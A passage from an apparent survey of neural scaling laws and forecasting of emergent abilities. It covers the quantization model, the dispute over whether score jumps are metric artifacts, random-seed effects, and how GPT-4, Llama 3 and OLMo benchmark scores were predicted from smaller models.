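- A model either has a skill or lacks it.
- It learns the most frequently needed skills first.
- The frequencies of the skills follow a power law.

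In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. Suppose the share of tokens that require the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.5. The first skill then covers 38% of tokens, the second 14% and the 300th 0.007%. Suppose also that each skill takes up a million parameters, and that the loss on a token is 5 if the model lacks the required skill and 1 if it has it.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Total loss | Loss on tokens needing skill 300 |
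|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 25 | 15.2% | 1.61 | 5 |
| 100 million | 100 | 7.6% | 1.31 | 5 |
| 400 million | 400 | 3.8% | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1.6 billion | 1,600 | 1.9% | 1.08 | 1 |

The part of the total loss above 1 follows a power law, halving with each fourfold increase in parameters. But the model learns skill 300 all at once when it reaches 300 million parameters, and the probability it assigns to the right answer on that skill's tokens jumps from 0.7% to 37%. This lowers the total loss by only 0.0003, and the smooth curve is made of many such steps.

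The general calculation starts from the frequencies, p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes them add up to 1. After the model has learned n skills, the share of tokens whose skill is still missing is approximately

Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1)).

If the loss on a token is b without its skill and a with it, the total loss is

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1)).

The number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, so the exponent for parameters is also α, which is 0.5 in the example.

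Michaud and colleagues assume that a model must see a skill used some minimum number of times in its training data before learning it. The number of skills it can learn then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). In the example, halving the avoidable loss takes four times as many parameters but eight times as much data.

Researchers could in principle use this theory to forecast an ability before any model has it. In the example, a skill needed for one token in a million would rank about 5,300th, so it should appear at around 5.3 billion parameters. Test scores would jump if a test relied on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies, and would rise gradually if the skills ranged from common to rare. But a real forecast would require a list of skills and their frequencies in the training text, which nobody has for a large model.

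The theory partly restates the power law in loss that it is meant to explain, because it assumes a power law in the frequencies. Its testable claims are that models learn skills abruptly and that the frequencies in real text have the right slope.

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfied their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Total loss fell smoothly while the networks learned individual subtasks suddenly. Even on this task, some of the theory's predictions were inaccurate. The predicted exponent for how loss falls with training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45.

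Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a token in the larger group draws on many skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

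"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimated how often skills are needed by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters during training. When the groups were ranked by size and plotted on logarithmic axes, their sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted −1.08. A slope of −1.24 would imply that loss falls with an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the 0.083 observed in Pythia. On an artificial task where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The result is compatible with the theory, but with errors this large, many other slopes would have been too.

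### Where the theories disagree

The two theories predict different scaling exponents for data. If α is the exponent for parameters, the data exponent is also α in the map theory, but it is smaller, at α/(α+1), in the quantization model. The table applies both rules to the fits from the previous section.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent predicted by the map theory | Data exponent predicted by the quantization model | Data exponent measured |
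|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, published | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |

Michaud and colleagues noted that DeepMind's exponents were slightly closer to their own prediction than to equality. The exponents from the later refit are closer to equality, as are Kaplan's, although neither theory predicts Kaplan's well. Michaud and colleagues considered the published evidence too messy to decide between the theories.

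The data may not need to contain a power law for scaling laws to appear. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports experiments with transformers that learned to predict random walks on graphs, in which each step depends only on the current position. The models followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. Language may still have such a structure, but observing a scaling law does not prove it.

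*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines elements of both theories. Its model resembles the quantization model under some conditions, but under others the loss depends on how closely a network can approximate the data as a whole. The paper also suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, which fits the Pythia results better than the idea that they learn skills strictly one by one.

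Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to the network itself. A language model of width m has to represent many more than m features, so the features overlap and interfere, which adds an error proportional to 1/m. The layers reduce other errors mainly by averaging. If this is right, a different network design might change how quickly loss falls. But several mechanisms can produce similar loss curves, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

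### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers have studied a few sudden changes in detail by looking inside networks during training. One of these changes involves induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Mrs. Dursley" has already appeared in a story, an induction head predicts "Dursley" the next time "Mrs." appears.

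*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training, in which models also become much better at using earlier text. The change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings, and it developed in the same way in small models trained on a different dataset. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a token if the word before it had previously been followed by a different token, as one would expect from a copying mechanism. Because the heads and the improvement appeared together, the heads help explain the jump but give no advance warning of it.

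Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, did find a sign of progress before the score changed. They trained networks on sparse parity, the puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used for their subtasks. In one version, a network sees strings of 50 random bits and must learn whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. It isn't told which three of the 50 matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets. A rule that uses only two of the right bits is no more accurate than guessing.

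In most of the networks, error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly to zero. The loss itself also stayed flat and then dropped, so the sudden improvement was not just a result of how researchers marked the answers, as some jumps in language models' scores may be.

While the error was flat, each update slightly favored the relevant bits, and these small changes accumulated until they affected the answers. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the network's weights had moved from their starting values. The largest movement grew steadily during the flat period, and its pattern differed from that of a network trained on noise. If the network had been guessing at random until it happened on the right bits, a few runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that training spends nearly all of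 its time with an error of at least 49%.

This result is encouraging for forecasting, but its scope is narrow. Barak and colleagues knew the solution in advance and used a theory to choose what to measure. They left open how far the finding extends to real tasks such as language. Their measure also tracks progress within one training run, whereas a developer planning a larger model needs to know how it will differ from the previous one.

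### Formulas that allow bends

Another approach is to fit curves that can change slope, without explaining why they do. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Here y is an error or loss, x is the resource, such as training data, and d is now the location of the bend. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and y − a has a slope of −c₀ on logarithmic axes. When x is far above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f controls how gradually the slope changes.

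Each bend adds three constants to the formula, and with enough bends it can fit almost any smooth curve. A good fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence that the formula predicts well, so Caballero and colleagues tested it on results from larger training sets that they had left out of the fit. It gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. The best of the four other formulas in each group came first on 10 image tasks and 2 language tasks. The table gives approximate errors for three cases.

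| Prediction | Plain power law | Power law with a floor | Formula with bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a language model with 1.07 billion parameters | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Error rate of one network on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | 13% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Error rate of another network on Caltech101, also images | 14% | 14% | 20% |

Adding a floor provides most of the benefit for the language model's loss. Adding bends greatly improves the prediction on ImageNet but worsens it on Caltech101.

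The main objection is that a bend is hard to fit before it appears in the data. Caballero and colleagues had this problem when they trained a transformer on four-digit addition. Its improvement sped up at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from training on at least 720 examples. They also averaged each result over more than 1,000 runs, which would take too much compute for large models.

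The formula shows why sharp bends are especially hard to anticipate. With c₁ = 2, a gradual bend (f = 1) has already lowered the part of the curve above the floor by 17% one tenth of the way to the bend, where x = d/10. At the same point, a sharp bend (f = 0.2) has lowered it by only 0.0004%, which is far too little to detect in noisy results. Even halfway to the sharp bend, the reduction is just 1.2%.

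*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The new formula gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Simplified versions that could fit the same range of shapes did worse overall, so its success doesn't come from flexibility alone. On the original Chinchilla runs, its error on the held-out losses was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. At a loss near 2, an error of 1.7% is about 0.03, roughly a fifth of the avoidable loss that the refitted formula gives for Chinchilla.

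The unified formula also predicted results on sparse parity, despite the long period without visible progress. But each measurement was again an average, this time over more than 100 runs. The team found that even in a simulation without noise, the formula could predict what came after each bend only if the fitted points lay close enough to it. Such formulas can help a developer estimate how far an improvement will go once it has begun, but they offer little help with an ability that none of its models has started to show.

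## Emergent abilities and the dispute over how they are measured

Networks trained on small puzzles can improve suddenly even when researchers measure the loss itself. For large language models, most reports of sudden improvement rest on task scores, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether the models change abruptly or the scoring makes it look that way. The answer affects how a developer should interpret scores that have stayed flat. If four successive models have scored zero on a task, the fifth may also score zero, or it may score 80%.

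### Scores that left chance level only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. Their examples came from earlier tests of model families including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its input and then tries a new problem without further training.

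The table gives the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above chance. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
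| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are upper limits, because each model family has only a few sizes. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter model was trained with 13 times the compute of the next smaller one, and the MMLU score could have risen above chance anywhere between the two. For PaLM on Word in Context, the corresponding gap in compute is almost ninefold.

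Wei and colleagues also stressed that the threshold for a task isn't fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, although it was trained with less compute. Training models to follow written instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

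Wei's definition combines a claim about the shape of a curve with a claim about forecasting, and the later dispute has run three questions together:

- Is the change abrupt?
- Could someone who had only the smaller models have foreseen it?
- Did anyone foresee it?

Whether an ability appears abruptly is a separate question from whether its appearance can be predicted. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a currency can drift slowly in a direction nobody expected. Even the question of abruptness can't be answered without more detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that informal talk of emergence doesn't specify what is being scaled, which questions the model has to answer or what counts as success.

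### Why scoring whole answers produces a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. Its main example is a metric that counts an answer of several tokens as correct only if every token is right.

Suppose that the answer has L tokens (L stands for length here, not loss) and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with p × p × p, and the whole answer with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

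| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each part of an answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 makes 80% fewer errors but still gets most answers wrong. The next improvement removes less than one error per answer, yet it raises the score by 56 percentage points.

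A scaling law supplies the values of p. If ℓ is the loss on each answer token, then p = e^(−ℓ), and the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−Lℓ). Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that this loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, so that ℓ = (c/N)^α for some constants c and α. The whole answer is then right with probability

exp(−L·(c/N)^α).

The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right reaches 50% when L·(c/N)^α equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model needs N = c·(L/0.69)^(1/α) parameters. If the loss on answer tokens halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, then 1/α is about 3.3, and a model must be ten times as large to reach 50% on answers twice as long. Accuracy on long answers therefore stays near zero over a range of model sizes in which accuracy on short answers visibly improves.

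The formula also limits how much the metric can explain. A longer answer moves the curve toward larger models but doesn't make it steeper when plotted against the logarithm of model size. At any length, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold fall in the loss per token, because ln 0.1 is 22 times ln 0.9. By the same reasoning, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition, between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, requires an 11-fold fall. Under Kaplan's law, loss on ordinary text falls by only 18% over that range.

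If each sum has three digits and errors in different digits are independent, the model's accuracy per digit would have been below 22% in the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. This improvement is still fast, but it would have been much easier to anticipate than the rise in whole-answer scores from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. The calculation is rough because a model that fails to carry a one will often get more than one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation.

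### Too few questions to see a small success rate

A test with 100 questions can't register a score between zero and 1%. A model that gives fully correct ten-token answers about 0.1% of the time has a 91% chance of failing all 100 questions, and a 38% chance of failing every question on a 1,000-question test. With 5,000 questions, the chance of scoring zero drops below 1%. A short test can therefore give several model sizes a score of zero even when accuracy improves tenfold from one size to the next.

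*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a way around this problem. Researchers sample answers to each question until one or two are correct, rather than stopping after a fixed number of tries, and then divide the number of successes by the number of tries. At a success rate of 0.1%, the first success takes about 1,000 tries on average. The method is less useful for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will soon succeed by luck, and the paper leaves such tests to future research.

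### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 models then available to the public, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy appeared to jump with model size on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

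This is good evidence that the small models had some of the ability, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because only four model sizes were available, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tasks and dozens of metrics. They used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics:

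- Exact String Match gives 1 point if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise.
- Multiple Choice Grade gives 1 point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task designers preferred, only 4 produced any cases on Wei's list. The 92% would mean little if nearly every task used only those two metrics, but Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under the others. They add that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search, and some will look like jumps by chance.

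"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored LaMDA on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump under Multiple Choice Grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where researchers had not reported any. One family of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump,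 but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim language models lack emergent abilities.

### When the whole answer is what matters

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance, noting that in many practical and policy settings the measure people care about is itself all-or-nothing. A bank can't use an account number with nine correct digits out of ten. If a ten-step task fails whenever one step fails, a model that is 90% reliable at each step fails 65% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable fails 10% of the time. A buyer would see a sudden change in what the model is useful for, even though its skill at each step improved gradually.

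The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people want. They advise forecasting with a smooth metric, or using enough test items if only an all-or-nothing score will do. A developer can also forecast per-token accuracy, p, and then calculate p^L to estimate the all-or-nothing score on answers of L tokens.

### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

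The other reply is that smooth metrics don't remove every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation in 2022, and found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models that scored near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. On those tasks, a model can give the right option a higher probability without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones.

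In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in scores as loss fell, instead of as model size grew. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals on 12 tasks. Models with equal loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the beginning. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

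For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the measurement with the probability of the correct option, which can change by any amount. It stayed flat and then turned upward at the same point. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument would predict, but Du and colleagues show that this improvement can be empty. Take a four-option test in which each letter is equally often correct, and two models that ignore the question:

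- A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest. Its average is 1.5.
- A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

Lower Brier scores are better, so the halved score looks like an improvement, although neither model has any knowledge of the answers. Only a score below 0.75 indicates some knowledge. Du and colleagues argue that the smooth LaMDA curves contain the same artifact, and that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline. This depends on their assumption that Schaeffer's team divided the scores by the number of options.

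The change that Du and colleagues found is a bend, after which scores climb gradually. It also explains why thresholds in model size keep moving. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on size as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach and N₀ is a constant. Setting this equal to the threshold loss η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

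N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

More training text lowers L∞, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes 2.8 billion parameters with 300 billion training tokens, but only 1.5 billion parameters with 1.4 trillion tokens. Losses on different text aren't comparable, so this example shows only the direction of the effect, and 2.2 can't serve as a universal threshold. Du and colleagues also caution that there may be no further thresholds for larger models to cross.

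Snell and colleagues also found a bend on MMLU and on a common-sense test when they measured the probability of the right answer. Lourie and colleagues conclude from this literature that well-chosen metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity of task scores.

### The same recipe with a different random seed

Nearly all of these comparisons use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repeating a run with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

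They first trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high when the successful group became the larger one. A series with only one run at each size could show a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

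Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 10% chance of seeing the first success at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. In the remaining 2% of cases, all four models fail. The developer could extrapolate the smooth average over many runs, but the result of the next run would still depend partly on luck.

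Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring did not cause the split. They did find one truly abrupt change. No run succeeded below a certain size, but very successful runs appeared once the models had three layers, or a width of two attention heads. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A developer who trains one model per size could therefore conclude that an ability needs a much larger model than it does.

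Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU they used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them again on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Each mixture had 80 runs. For the smaller model:

- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero.
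- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, every run scored around chance or better.

With 10% MMLU questions, all runs of the larger model were around chance or better. Loss on the MMLU answers also fell into two groups, but loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak, so it would not have shown that the runs differed. The runs near zero had failed to produce answers in the required format, so this experiment is better evidence about how models learn to take the test than about how they learn the subject matter. It also retrained damaged models, which may vary more than complete runs do.

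*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects this randomness to attention heads, the components of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. Altering the activity of a few heads in pretrained models produced abilities before they would have appeared naturally. This suggests that a model whose score is still flat can be missing only one small piece of an ability.

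### Forecasting from models that still fail

Snell and colleagues tried to predict where scores would rise above chance, using only models that had not reached that point. They fine-tuned these models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples moves the starting point to a still higher loss. Measuring this shift for several amounts of data makes it possible to estimate where improvement would start with almost no fine-tuning examples.

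They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = b + s·max(T − loss, 0),

where b is the chance level, s is the slope and T is the loss at which improvement begins. With D fine-tuning examples, the starting point follows

T(D) = r + k·(log D)^a,

where r, k and a are constants fitted to the results. To get the forecast for an ordinary prompted model, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

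Snell and colleagues tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with available copies saved partway through training. They fitted it to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on four tasks, and checked the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion models. All four predicted starting points were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable copies from the fit to see how early the method would have worked.

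| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K math problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method therefore recovers a little warning from models that seem to show none. A developer whose next model will use ten times the compute would be outside the tested range. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts, which were made from a thousandth of the compute but for tasks where scores had already begun to rise. The allowed error of 0.1 is also fairly generous. In a separate experiment, they equated a loss difference of 0.15 with a 4.6-fold difference in model size.

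That experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored 0.16% at best. Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models during training for early signs of a new ability. Induction heads, components that copy earlier text, depend on another component that forms first and attends to the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, the time this earlier component formed predicted almost exactly the order in which the runs learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning time was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A forecast based only on the models'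 size and settings would have given the same time for all 30.

Howe registered the predictions before collecting the data, so the result is stronger evidence that the method can predict abilities than a formula fitted afterward would be. But the method requires a known precursor, and researchers have identified precursors for very few abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that changes in a model's internals and in its behavior need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt, so even if a precursor gives good warning of one ability, another ability may have none.

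### Who predicted what

Predicting an emergent ability means naming it, and the scale at which it will appear, before anyone trains the model. Even experienced developers can guess wrong, as happened with the Word in Context test. GPT-3 failed the test, and scores stayed flat as the model was scaled up. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. The largest version of Google's PaLM later passed, although it also reads in one direction. Wei and colleagues point out that more scale had been enough.

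The later research does not change that record, because most of it explains results that were already public. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that better measurements would have revealed progress in GPT-3's arithmetic, and Du and colleagues identified their threshold from completed curves. Snell and colleagues fitted their formula without the larger models' scores, but they chose tasks on which they knew those models had improved. Yudkowsky's complaint in 2026 that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss therefore concerns the third question. Even if he is right, someone might have been able to make such predictions with finer scoring, more test items and repeated runs.

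All of these methods also start from a task someone has already chosen. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest models still did no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. Developers can monitor those tasks, but fine-tuning and finer scoring give no warning of an ability nobody has thought to test, such as the one Ganguli and colleagues found for predicting reoffending.

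## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

A developer can try to forecast a large model's scores on chosen tasks before paying to train it. OpenAI and Meta did this for GPT-4 and Llama 3, and other teams have since tested similar methods and published their results for each task. Some of these forecasts missed by less than one percentage point and others by more than ten, depending mainly on the task and on how much larger the target model was than the models used to make the forecast.

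### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

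The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which a model passes if its code works. OpenAI took the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averaged the results, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a power law, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the hardest ones.

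Even a perfect forecast of this average doesn't determine the score. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that solves each half the time has an average log pass rate of −0.69 and an expected score of 50%. A model that always solves one and solves the other a quarter of the time has the same average log pass rate, but its expected score is 62.5%.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

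*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its largest model's score on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. Meta first fitted a curve relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly lower than the actual score. But one or two published successes give little idea of how often a company's method would fail.

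### How errors build up across two steps

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of two larger models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. At the H100 price and utilization assumed earlier for GPT-3, the ladder would cost about $10,000 and the two large models about $1 million. The largest run in the ladder used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated about 80-fold in compute for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200-fold for the 13-billion-parameter model.

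For the MMLU exam questions, the first curve gave the loss on the text of the correct answer, measured per byte to reduce the effect of the tokenizer:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24.

The second curve turned this loss into a score:

score = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))).

When the loss is high, the score levels off at 26%, about what guessing would achieve with four options. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the three terms of the loss are 0.45, 0.21 and 0.09, which add up to 0.75. The second curve converts this to a score of 51.5%, while the true score was about 49%. The original forecast was off by only 0.6 points, so most of the gap between 51.5% and the true score comes from rounding in the published constants.

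Suppose that the predicted loss is wrong by δ, and that the second curve, f, would be wrong by ε even if it started from the true loss. Then

error in the score ≈ f′(L)·δ + ε,

where f′(L) is the slope of the second curve. For MMLU, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted score by 0.8 points. A steeper curve does more damage. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a measure of loss that takes account of the wrong answers. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, accuracy went from chance to 83% as this measure fell from 0.69 to 0.65, so an error of 0.01 was worth about 8 points.

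The two sources of error can add up or cancel. The table gives percentage errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the original measure of loss.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error of the second curve, given the true loss | Error in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
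| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the second curve gave too low a score for any given loss, so both errors lowered the forecast. On Social IQa, the two errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was more accurate than either step. Across the eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Forecasts for four benchmarks were within about 2 points, while those for ARC-Challenge were off by 10 and 11.

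A developer can get some warning of which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each task fluctuated over the last ten saved copies of their largest ladder model, and found that this correlated strongly with the second curve's later error (0.82 over ten tasks). Small tests are also noisy. OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, has only 500 items, so a model that is right half the time will typically score about 2.2 points away from 50% by chance, compared with 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Using a smaller ladder also made forecasts worse. Cutting its compute from 3.2% of that of the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.1% raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

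In all these results, the model's answer is taken to be the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. In the more familiar format, the model sees the options and replies with a letter, and small models score no better than chance. The two large models learned this format abruptly partway through training, at the same point on every task. To forecast their final MMLU scores in this format, Bhagia and colleagues needed results from the first quarter to half of the large models' training runs, by which time a developer has already spent much of the money.

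### Averages over many tasks

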